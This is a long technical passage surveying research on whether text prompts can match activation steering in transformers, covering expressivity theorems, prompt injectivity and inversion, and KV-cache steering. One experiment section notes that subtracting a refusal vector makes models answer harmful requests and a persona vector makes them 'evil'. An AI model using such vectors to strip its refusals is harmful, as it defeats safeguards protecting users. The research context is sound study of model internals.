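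Yu and colleagues start their proof from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. They assign a token to each variable and build a small transformer that computes what fraction of the text each token makes up. A variable counts as true if its token is common in the prompt and false if it is absent, so the prompt "aaabbb" makes a and b true and c false. The required answer has one step per clause, and the transformer gives the correct next token a high probability only if the prompt's choices satisfy that clause. A working prompt therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, apart from the all-true and all-false solutions, which are easy to check separately.

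Failing to find a text prompt equivalent to a steering vector doesn't prove that none exists. Yu and colleagues point out that their result concerns the best possible prompt, while most practical searches stop at one that is better only than similar prompts.

### Tasks that no text prompt can cover

Suppose the queries are fixed, no query is the beginning of another, and the answers have a maximum length. Yu and colleagues prove that someone who knows the queries can build a transformer that can be prompted to give any set of answers. The prompt only needs to be about as long as all the answers combined. The proof uses the counting argument in reverse. There are enough prompts of about this length to assign a different one to each set of answers, and a large enough transformer can memorise which answers go with each prompt.

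If answers can be arbitrarily long, then for any transformer there are some sets of queries for which no single prompt can produce all the desired answers. The proof uses two different queries of equal length whose desired answers are long and identical except for the last token, which must be A for the first query and B for the second. There are only finitely many short prompts, and each makes only finitely many answers probable, so for some long answers no short prompt works. With a long prompt, the query sits between the prompt and the answer so far, which are both long and the same in the two cases. The query's share of the attention shrinks toward zero as these get longer, so the model's output at the last step is almost the same for both queries. If A has a probability of 0.9 after the first query, B can't have a probability much more than 0.1 after the second.

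Yu and colleagues present this as a fundamental difference from soft prompts, which earlier papers proved complete, meaning able to produce any required set of answers. The results aren't directly comparable, because the soft-prompt theorems concern finite sets of examples and mostly use a transformer built for the purpose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the settings are "quite different", and their own positive result shows that text prompts are also complete under similar conditions.

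The negative proof also seems to work for prompts that aren't text. If the entries of a soft prompt are 16-bit numbers, there are finitely many soft prompts of each length and their entries have a maximum size, so both steps of the argument should still hold. The difference that clearly remains between soft prompts and text prompts is capacity, since one vector can hold as much information as thousands of tokens.

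### Short prompts and long prompts

Two further theorems concern the length of the prompt relative to the answer. In the first, Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, then for long enough answers, adding the prompt barely changes the average loss per token. They compare the model's output with and without the prompt after the same $i$ tokens of the answer, and show that the difference shrinks as $i$ grows. If all tokens received equal attention, a ten-token prompt would get 10% of it among 90 other tokens and 0.1% among 9,990.

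A prompt can have a lasting effect on an answer even if its average effect per token is small. Suppose a model starts its reply in German with probability 0.001, and a prompt raises this to 0.9. After one German sentence, the model continues in German with or without the prompt, because it attends to what it has already written. The prompt makes the German answer 900 times more probable, but over 1,000 tokens this changes the loss by less than 0.007 per token. A short prompt can determine which of its habitual ways of writing a model uses. It does much less for an answer that the model would get wrong at many separate points, such as a long proof. Full-sequence steering isn't diluted over a long answer in this way, because it adds the vector again at every new token.

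The second theorem covers prompts much longer than the query and the answer. With such a prompt, two queries of the same length that end in the same token get almost the same output, which Yu and colleagues call the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The gap between the outputs shrinks in proportion to the combined length of the query and the answer so far, divided by the length of the prompt. Suppose 90 such queries need 90 different answers, each longer than its query. With a long enough prompt, the average loss can't fall much below ln 90, the loss from guessing at random among the 90.

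A prompt whose length grows in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems. In one example, the prompt is $3L$ copies of token A, the query is $2L$ tokens, and the answer is up to $3L$ copies of token B. While the model writes the answer, A makes up at least 5/8 of the text if the query is all A, and at most 3/5 if the query is all B. A model that responds to this fraction can therefore tell the two queries apart at any $L$. The example shows this only for some transformers, and no prompt can change the output of a transformer that ignores its input.

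### What remains at real lengths

The theorems are asymptotic. They prove that a long enough answer or prompt has the stated effect, but not how long it must be in an actual chat model. That length depends on how sharply the model can focus its attention. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of scores, so a token whose score is 10 higher than every other token's gets as much attention as 22,000 other tokens together. A model with attention heads that produce such gaps can pick out an instruction or a query from a very long text.

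Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. The short prompt was "Please provide a strict proof step by step". For each problem, the proportional prompt was a hint condensed from the solution to about a tenth of its length. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table gives the number of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

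| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Proportional | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short prompt changed none of the totals, even with ten attempts, although it tended to make the first mistake come later in the answer. This fits the theorem about short prompts. But the two longer prompts, unlike the short one, contain ideas from the solutions, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement is due to length.

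The long prompt helped less than the single hint, partly because models borrowed a method from the wrong problem. One model tried to solve a logarithm problem with a technique for counting arrangements. Still, every model did much better with the long prompt than with none. The models matched many problems with the right hint, which they could not have done if a prompt of this length had swamped the queries.

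### Prompts as programs

Some results seem to contradict these limits. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right text prompt, a property called Turing completeness. The vocabulary has 23 tokens, and the prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The instructions move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol. The user's input follows the program. The transformer then writes out each step as it runs the program, and looks back at this record to work out the current state of the tapes. It writes the final answer at the end, between two markers.

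The program's influence never fades, even though its length is fixed and the output can be any length. This is because Qiu and colleagues assume hardmax attention, in which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight, however many others there are. Yu and colleagues assume softmax attention and activations of limited size, so every token gets some weight and a long text dilutes each one. Qiu and colleagues' transformer also needs more precise numbers for longer computations. Meyer and colleagues prove that any transformer with fixed precision has only a finite set of possible outputs, even with prompts of unlimited length.

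Trained models can also run programs, with some outside help. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used a Lag system, an old model of computation that rewrites a string of symbols. At each step, the system looks up the symbols at the front of the string in a table of rules, adds the result to the end and removes a symbol from the front. They proved that 2,027 rules are enough to simulate a universal computer, and found one system prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

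*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the table to 1,857 rules and did the same with Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. The growing string serves as memory, but the model receives only the system prompt and two symbols at a time, so a long input or answer can't weaken the prompt's effect.

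Lewandowski and colleagues also made untrained models with random weights execute all 1,857 rules by training a separate network to choose how to encode the symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because suitable prompts become easier to find, but doesn't give the model its computational power.

Universality in this sense doesn't make text prompts equivalent to steering. Steering changes the probabilities of what comes directly after the ordinary query, and a text prompt has to make the same change to count as output-equivalent. To get a polite reply through universality, someone would have to write a program for polite replies, translate the customer's query into the system's symbols, run the model for a huge number of steps and translate the result back.

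### Forcing a single token

The simplest test of direct control is whether a prompt can make a chosen token the most probable next token. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens to put in front of each. They used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now old models.

They found a prompt that produced the token that actually came next in the article in at least 97% of 5,000 cases. For the 75 tokens that were already most likely, the figure was at least 85%. When they drew targets evenly from the whole likelihood ranking, they succeeded in 46% of cases with Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets they could reach, a token's original rank had little to do with the length of the prompt it needed.

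These percentages are lower bounds, because a better search might have found more working prompts. In each failure, either the search missed a working prompt or no prompt works with the model's weights. A shortage of candidates can't explain the failures, since Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts.

Bhargava and colleagues prove that the weights of a single attention layer can make a target output unreachable for every prompt of a given length. The content tokens contribute to the layer's output, and part of that contribution may point away from the target. The prompt has to cancel this part, but each added token can cancel only a limited amount, which depends on the weight matrices and the size of the token's vector. The limit on what $k$ tokens can cancel is proportional to $k$, and if more than that must be canceled, no prompt of $k$ tokens can reach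 the target. The same limit applies to soft-prompt vectors of the same maximum size.

### Reaching a whole distribution

Output equivalence requires matching the full next-token distribution, not just the top token. Text prompts can produce only a countable set of these distributions, so most targets have no exact match. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how controllable generative models are, therefore tests for coarse-grained matches. One can also measure how close a prompt can get to the target distribution.

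Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, did this with prompts of five tokens or five soft vectors. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the target and model distributions are identical. If the target gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

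The error depended strongly on the target's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. When a target put almost all the probability on one token, soft prompts matched it with near-zero error. Targets spread over nearly the whole vocabulary were also fairly easy to match. Those in between were the hardest, and the prompted model usually spread its probability more evenly than the target. Soft prompts generally got closer to the target than text prompts did, and prompts that mixed tokens with soft vectors improved as the share of soft vectors rose. Longer prompts didn't change the pattern.

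Untrained models showed the same pattern, so training isn't the cause. Wang, Zhu and Shi suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax step, but leave the question open. One known restriction is the softmax bottleneck, which arises because the final vector has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. It also restricts steering, because a steered vector goes through the same output layer. Steering may therefore also fail to produce a random target that no prompt can produce.

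A fairer test for text uses targets that a language model can produce. Wang, Zhu and Shi fed random tokens to Llama3.2-1B and used the 100 resulting distributions as targets. Text prompts got consistently closer to these than to artificial targets with the same entropy. The random tokens that produced each target were an exact text prompt for it, so any remaining error came from the search or the five-token limit. Soft prompts also did better on distributions from other language models than on artificial ones.

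Chat training seems to make some distributions harder to reach. In a smaller test, the targets spread probability evenly over 100 words of one type, such as nouns or verbs. In all three comparisons, the version of the model trained to follow instructions had a larger error than the original. None of these experiments used a steered model's output as the target, and such outputs need not resemble anything the unsteered model produces from text.

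## Can any text reproduce the internal state that steering produces?

Text can produce only separate points in the space of a model's internal states, and steering almost always produces a state that isn't one of them. Mishra and colleagues proved this for steering applied at every token, building on an earlier theorem that different prompts leave a transformer in different internal states. Both results are about exact equality, so a prompt might still produce a state close to the steered one, or the same answer from a different state.

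### Different prompts give different states

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different vectors at the last token position, even though normalisation discards the size of a vector and attention blends many values into one average. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights that the model had before training.

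A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows the idea. Suppose one prompt leads to the state $\theta^2$ and another to $3\theta - 2$. The squared difference between them is

$$h(\theta) = (\theta^2 - 3\theta + 2)^2$$

which is zero only at $\theta$ = 1 and $\theta$ = 2. If we draw $\theta$ at random between 0 and 10, the probability of getting exactly 1 or exactly 2 is zero.

The same reasoning works for a real model with billions of weights. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token state for prompt $s$ under weights $\theta$, and let $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$ for two different prompts $s$ and $s'$. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Every operation in a transformer has this property if the MLPs use a smooth activation function such as GELU, and composing the operations preserves it. A real-analytic function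 is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore only had to find one setting of the weights, called a witness, at which $h$ isn't zero. If the prompts end in different tokens, they choose weights so that the layers add nothing and the last state is the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, then give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts end in the same token but differ earlier, they make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy that token into the last state. A finite context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same last state also has measure zero.

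Training doesn't undo this. To do so in the one-weight model, it would have to move a whole range of starting weights onto exactly 1 or exactly 2. A step of gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. This map can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a set of measure zero, it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. So after any finite number of steps, the probability that the weights produce any collision is still zero.

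von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-token states in every layer, and points out what the argument leaves out. It doesn't cover training that clips gradients or rounds the weights at each update. Developers of large models commonly do both, so the theorem describes an idealised version of their training.

There is also an exception that depends on how a model represents position. To distinguish prompts of different lengths, the proof uses position vectors that the model adds to the token embeddings, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rotate the queries and keys instead, so without a start token they would give the same last state for one copy of a token as for two. Every position has the same value vector, so the weighted average is the same whatever the weights are, and this repeats in each layer. Adding a start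 token to every prompt removes the exception. If attention is equal across positions, the start token gets half the weight with one copy and a third with two, so the states differ.

### Collisions and near misses

The difference shrinks as the repetition gets longer. The start token gets 1/51 of the weight after 50 copies and 1/52 after 51. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that if information about position fades with distance, two prompts that differ only by one extra repeat of the last token have final states that become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow. They then gave Gemma 7B rows of ones that differed in length by one digit. At around 50 digits, the gap between the final states was close to the smallest difference the model's number format can represent.

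Different prompts made of ordinary text seem to produce clearly distinct states. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs in several models. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. For Gemma-3-1B, this produced more than 343 billion pairs, and none collided.

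The effect of rounding depends on whether the weights or the states are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models in 4 or 8 bits and still found no collisions. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, but that model still computes finely graded states. Rounding the states can make two nearby states identical. Von Strauss rounded the states in Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions among the sampled prompts at 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

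### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt produces different states, the states identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. SipIt relies on the vector at each position depending only on the token there and the tokens before it.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "ab". SipIt runs the model on each token, and only "a" gives the first recorded vector. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" gives the second recorded vector. A prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ needs at most $T \times V$ trials, while testing whole prompts could take $V^T$. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million trials instead of 10⁹⁴.

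SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts, 10 of them random strings, each 20 tokens long. It recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered all 50 test prompts on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

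Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 web-text prompts for GPT-2 and also recovered every prompt exactly. Their own method, which adjusts a free input vector until it reproduces the recorded state and only then looks for a matching token, reached 97.5% at best. When the recovered text was right, its states matched the recorded ones with an error of around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger, so a true match is easy to recognise, at least in GPT-2.

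SipIt still finds the right token when noise shifts the state at each position by less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. A steering vector this weak would count as noise, so SipIt would return the original text.

### Why steered states miss the reachable ones

Steering can produce states that no prompt reaches because the finitely many possible prompts produce only isolated points in a continuous space. Injectivity alone doesn't make those states unreachable.

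The gaps disappear if someone can choose every input vector freely. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* demonstrates this with input vectors that make GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained.

Mishra and colleagues show in three theorems that steering lands in the gaps. The simplest case has random weights $\Theta$ and a random steering vector $v$. Let $r_i$ be the vector that the model computes at position $i$ of the steered run, before the addition of $v$. Let $r'_k$ be the vector at position $k$ when the unmodified model reads some candidate prompt. The squared distance between the steered state and the candidate's state is

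$$g(\Theta, v) = \lVert r'_k - (r_i + v)\rVert^2$$

The function $g$ is real-analytic in the weights and the vector together. When $v$ is zero, $g$ becomes the function $h$ from the injectivity proof, which isn't zero everywhere. So $g$ isn't zero everywhere either, and a random choice of weights and vector gives an exact match with probability zero.

The argument is more direct for steering at a single layer. The vector $r_i$ in that layer depends only on the text and the layers below, so a match requires $v$ to equal $r'_k - r_i$ exactly. Finitely many prompts give finitely many such differences, and a vector drawn from a continuous range will almost surely equal none of them.

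Real steering vectors, however, aren't random. A vector made by subtracting average activations depends on the same weights as the states that prompts produce. Mishra and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. A difference of averages is still a real-analytic function of the weights, so one witness for each pair of prompts is again enough.

This theorem applies only when each set contains at least two texts. With one text in each set, steering can produce a state that a text also produces. For example, adding Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector, with a coefficient of 1, to the state for "Hate" gives exactly the state for "Love".

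Mishra and colleagues also assume that the texts don't all have the same length, and that there is no position at which every text in a set has the same token. They consider both assumptions realistic, but the assumption about tokens, taken literally, is false for chat models, because the chat format puts the same special tokens at the start of every prompt. The proof seems to need much weaker assumptions, since the witnesses fail only in special cases, such as when all the texts in one set end in one token and all the texts in the other set end in a different one.

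The witnesses also use position vectors added to the embeddings to compare states at different positions, and none of the three model families in the experiments has these vectors. Those models would need other witnesses, which probably exist because one setting of the weights is enough for each pair of prompts, but the written proof doesn't provide them.

The third theorem shows that even if someone chooses the vector to force a match at one position, the match almost surely breaks at the next token. For example, suppose the state has two entries, and "Hate" gives (1, 0) while "Love" gives (4, 2). Adding the vector (3, 2) turns the first into the second. Suppose the next token is "is", for which the unmodified model gives (2, 5) after "Hate" and (6, 5) after "Love". Steering adds (3, 2) again and gives (5, 7), which doesn't match (6, 5). To match a whole steered answer, a prompt would need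 a coincidence of probability zero at every token.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Nobody can check every prompt, so experiments can only support the theorems. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that reproduce the steered internal state in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used two kinds of steering vector, refusal and persona, with ten test prompts for each. Subtracting the refusal vector makes a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and adding the persona vector gives the model an "evil" character.

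SipIt recovered the test prompts from the unsteered states of all three models. With steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close to the steered one. A 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar results.

This test covers only prompts that line up with the original prompt position by position. At the first position, SipIt compares the steered state with the states of single tokens. It doesn't test prompts with extra text in front, where a user would normally put an instruction.

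Mishra and colleagues then made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise changed only a few tokens. When they ran the recovered prompts without steering, the models behaved normally. Stronger steering moved the states further away, but the nearest tokens were still mostly the original ones.

This may seem odd, but it follows from the geometry. Let $r$ be the original token's state and $c$ the state of some other token. The steered state $r + v$ is closer to $c$ than to $r$ only if

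$$2\,v \cdot (c - r) > \lVert c - r\rVert^2$$

so the vector has to point towards $c$. Suppose $r$ is (0, 0), $c$ is (3, 0) and $v$ is (0, 10). The steered state is 10 away from $r$ and about 10.4 away from $c$, so the original token is still the nearest. Doubling $v$ doesn't change that, because $v$ is at right angles to the line between the two tokens. In a space with a thousand or more dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. The result suggests that the refusal and persona vectors don't point from one token towards another. It doesn't rule out that a longer prompt could move the states in the same direction as the vector.

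Mishra and colleagues tested prompts with extra text by placing between 1 and 64 worked examples before each query in the refusal set. They used the same query and the same steered answer in the prompted and steered runs, and measured the distance between the two runs' states at matching tokens. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples made the model refuse less often. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

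So text can change the same behaviour as steering while moving the states further from the steered ones. The size of the increase in distance is harder to interpret because the only baseline was the query with no examples, and some of the increase may come from the length of the added text rather than its content.

Mishra and colleagues also tried GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results. GEPA typically produced prompts that told the models to repeat the steered answer. The models didn't produce that answer, and their internal states didn't match the steered ones.

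This led to a more direct test, in which the researchers showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its states at the copied tokens still differed from those of the steered run. Identical text therefore doesn't require identical states. Matching text is weaker than output equivalence, though, because two runs can produce the same tokens with different probabilities. A prompt that already contains the answer also elicits nothing new from the model.

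The last search used prefix-tuning, with 1 to 15 trained positions for each prompt. Even the best prefixes didn't reproduce the steered answers. Mishra and colleagues point out that their theorems don't apply here, because a prefix needn't correspond to text. The failure is probably due more to the training than to any limit on what prefixes can do, since in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained input vectors alone made a Llama model of the same size recite long texts.

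### What an exact miss means

The theorems apply to steering vectors of any strength. If we multiply the politeness vector by a billionth, the steered state is still almost surely unreachable, even though no customer could notice a difference in the answers. Unreachability therefore can't explain why steering works, and it isn't evidence that steering produces behaviour that text can't.

Two different text prompts also fail the exact test when compared with each other. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the injectivity theorem from the last state to the next-token probabilities, so two different prompts almost surely give at least slightly different probabilities. By that standard, "Answer politely." and "Please answer politely." aren't output-equivalent, though anyone who wanted a polite answer would treat them as interchangeable.

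It is therefore more useful to ask how close a prompt can come to a steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. One possible yardstick is the smallest distance between real prompts, which was 0.62 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B in Nikolaou and colleagues' sample. If a prompt produced a state within that distance of the steered one, the two states would be at least as close as any two prompts in the sample. Researchers would still need to check this against the model's answers, since some directions in the space affect the output much more than others.

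Mishra and colleagues describe steering as pushing activations off the "manifold" of states that text can reach. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, but the states that text can reach are separate points. Other researchers use "manifold" to mean the region where a model's activations normally lie, and a steered state can be well inside that region even if no text can produce it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that such a region exists and models capability loss as increasing with how far steering moves activations from it.

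The path steering takes through activation space also affects how natural the outputs are. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used simple questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations in a straight line from one answer to another produced output probabilities far from any the model gives naturally, while moving them along a curve fitted to natural activations kept the probabilities much closer to natural ones. Most points on the curve are presumably also unreachable by any text, so exact reachability doesn't distinguish the two kinds of steering.

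Mishra and colleagues also leave open the effect of number rounding. Their proofs treat states as real numbers, but a computer can store only finitely many different vectors. In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 16-bit entries, one vector holds 32,768 bits, and each prompt token conveys about 17. Beyond roughly 1,930 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a state at the last position. At that length, the argument that prompts can reach too few states for steering to hit one by accident no longer works for a single position.

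The counting argument also works for longer prompts. A prompt that fills a 128,000-token window contains about 2.2 million bits, enough to specify the vectors at 66 positions at most. If steering changes the states at 100 positions, prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, even with rounding. This count doesn't show whether a prompt can reproduce a particular steered run.

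Mishra and colleagues don't always distinguish states from behaviour. In the abstract in the conference listing, they ask whether text can produce "steered activation states". In a later version, they ask the same about "steered behavior", and they write in a caption that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. Their theorems prove this only for states. The copying test and the worked examples show that text can produce some of the same words, or a similar drop in refusals, through different internal states.

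*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that large families of steering vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour which vector produced it. A prompt therefore doesn't have to reproduce the internal states that a vector produces to lead to the same behaviour.

### What carries over to steering only the prompt

Mishra and colleagues' theorems assume that the vector is present at every position in the prompt and the answer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists three other placements in use: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token only, and generated tokens only. The placement determines how strong the vector can be before most answers become incoherent. In a Gemma model, this happened at a strength of 3 with steering at every token and at 5 with steering at all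 prompt tokens. With steering at only the last prompt token, most answers stayed coherent at strengths up to 50.

Part of the result still holds if steering stops before the answer begins. The state at each steered prompt position is a natural state plus a vector. If the vector is random, this sum almost surely differs from every state that text can produce, so exact state equivalence fails. The same reasoning should apply to vectors computed as differences of averages.

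The unmodified model computes the states at the generated tokens, using a cache that steering has altered. These states are still real-analytic functions of the weights and the steering vector, so probably no prompt can produce them either. But the published theorems don't cover them, and a proof would need new witnesses.

The theorem about forced matches depends most on steering every token. Suppose someone subtracts the input embedding of "Hate" from that of "Love" and adds the difference only to the embedding of the word "Hate" in a prompt. The model then receives the same input as if the user had typed "Love" instead, so all later states match and the intervention is state-equivalent to a text prompt. Adding the same vector to every token would break the match at the next word.

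If the change happens in a middle layer instead, the match is only partial. The state at that word can equal the state for "Love" from that layer up, if the rest of the text is the same. But the lower layers' cache still holds the keys and values for "Hate". Later tokens attend to these, so the states of those tokens usually differ from what they would be after "Love".

Editing the cache in every layer removes this obstacle. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes the stored keys and values at one token position in each layer, once, after the model has processed the prompt. If the changes were exactly the differences between the keys and values of the two words, the model would process every later token as if the prompt had contained "Love". Changes that don't correspond to any word aren't guaranteed to match the effect of a prompt.

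Even a vector that matches no word can sometimes reproduce the effect of added text within one attention head. Zhu and Zhu extend their one-token result to several prompt tokens. They add the same vector to a group of existing tokens, which multiplies their attention weights by the same factor and shifts their average value. They choose the vector to produce the required average value, then adjust the total weight by moving along a direction that affects keys but not values. This works only if the head has such a direction and moving along it changes the query's attention scores. The vector depends on the query, so one that works for one generated token may not work for the next.

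## When does steering only the prompt act like adding words?

Steering only the prompt is the kind of steering closest to prompting. Like a prompt, it doesn't edit activations during generation and affects the answer almost entirely through the key-value cache, so we can compare an edited cache with one that text produces.

### The cache of a real text

Suppose someone runs a text through a model, saves the keys and values, and later loads them in front of a query. The model then behaves exactly as if the text were in the prompt because, as with a saved soft prompt, later text can't affect these keys and values. Pustovit (2026) proves this layer by layer in *Knowledge Packs*.

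Pustovit then gave two models a total of 700 questions, along with paragraphs that could help answer them. The models gave identical answers every time, whether the paragraphs were supplied as text or as a saved cache. Qwen3-8B answered 65.2% of the questions correctly with either method, and 28.4% without the paragraphs.

The cache has to come from exactly the right text. When Pustovit left out the chat format's special markers, accuracy fell by about six percentage points. Accuracy also fell by six points, from 84% to 78%, when Pustovit computed the caches of two texts separately and joined them. This drop happened because the positions in both caches started from zero, so no single text could have produced the joined cache.

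Deliberate edits also produce caches that match no text, and such a cache can have less effect than text. Pustovit ran pairs of code examples through the model, one with careful error handling and one without, and added the difference between their cached values (careful minus careless) to those of a new prompt. On 15 programming tasks, scored from 0 to 9 for signs of defensive coding, the best edit raised Qwen3-8B's average from 0.60 to 1.93, while placing examples in the prompt as text raised it to 3.67.

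Applying the same arithmetic to the keys as well made most of the code invalid. These models rotate their keys according to position, so subtracting keys from different positions mixes differences in position with differences in content.

Steering the last prompt token, unlike steering earlier ones, also changes the first token of the answer directly. A method that edits only the cache can't change the first answer token by editing the last prompt token's key and value, because the model has already computed the first answer token's probabilities by the time they are in the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* solves this by adding a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The edited entry is then one position back, where it can affect the whole answer.

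### One altered token in place of two

An attention head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers illustrates how Zhu and Zhu's one-token result works. This example omits the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

Two tokens each have key 0 and value 0. A user adds a third token with key ln 2 and value 3. For a query of 1, the unnormalized attention weights are 1, 1 and 2, so the head outputs (1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 3) / 4 = 1.5.

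We can get the same output without the third token by changing the key and value of one of the old tokens. The old token and the added one have a combined weight of 1 + 2 = 3, so the altered token needs the key ln 3. Their weighted average value is (1 × 0 + 2 × 3) / 3 = 2, so it needs the value 2. The head then outputs (1 × 0 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 1.5, as before.

In this example we set the key and the value separately, which steering can't do. A steering vector changes the token's residual stream, and the model computes both the key and the value from the result. Zhu and Zhu solve this with a vector made of two parts:

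$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_p$ are the residual-stream vectors of the old token and the added one, and $a_t$ and $a_p$ are their attention weights. The first part gives the altered token the right value. The second part moves the token by an amount set by $c$ along a direction $z$ that changes its key but not its value, so that its attention weight is also right.

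The theorem requires a direction that leaves the value unchanged but changes the attention score for the current query. A single head usually has one. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries and a value has 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the score.

### Which queries the match covers

The altered token is built for one query, but each token of the answer has its own query. Here are the outputs in the example at several queries:

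| Query | With the added token | With the altered token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.93 |

At query 2, the added token's weight rises to 4 and the altered token's weight rises to 9, so the outputs are 12/6 = 2.0 and 18/10 = 1.8, respectively. As the query grows, the output with the added token approaches 3 and the output with the altered token approaches 2. The altered cache contains no value as high as 3, so no query can produce that output.

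The outputs agree at query 0 only by coincidence. If the untouched token had a value of 1 instead of 0, the outputs at query 0 would be 1.33 and 1.5. They would still agree at query 1, at 1.75, because the altered token has both the right weight and the right value.

Zhu and Zhu describe a set of queries for which the match is certain to hold. For a query to be in the set, its change from the original query must be at right angles to two directions. The first is the difference between the added token's key and the old token's key, which controls how the head divides its attention between them. The second is the change steering makes to the old token's key, which controls how much steering multiplies that token's weight. In a head with 128-entry keys, the query can still vary in 126 or 127 dimensions, but the set excludes any query that changes the balance of attention between the old token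 and the added one.

Outside the set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance $\rho$ between the new query and the set:

$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}} - o_{\text{prompt}} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{D\,\big(2\lVert \Delta k\rVert + \lVert \delta k\rVert\big)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\;\rho$$

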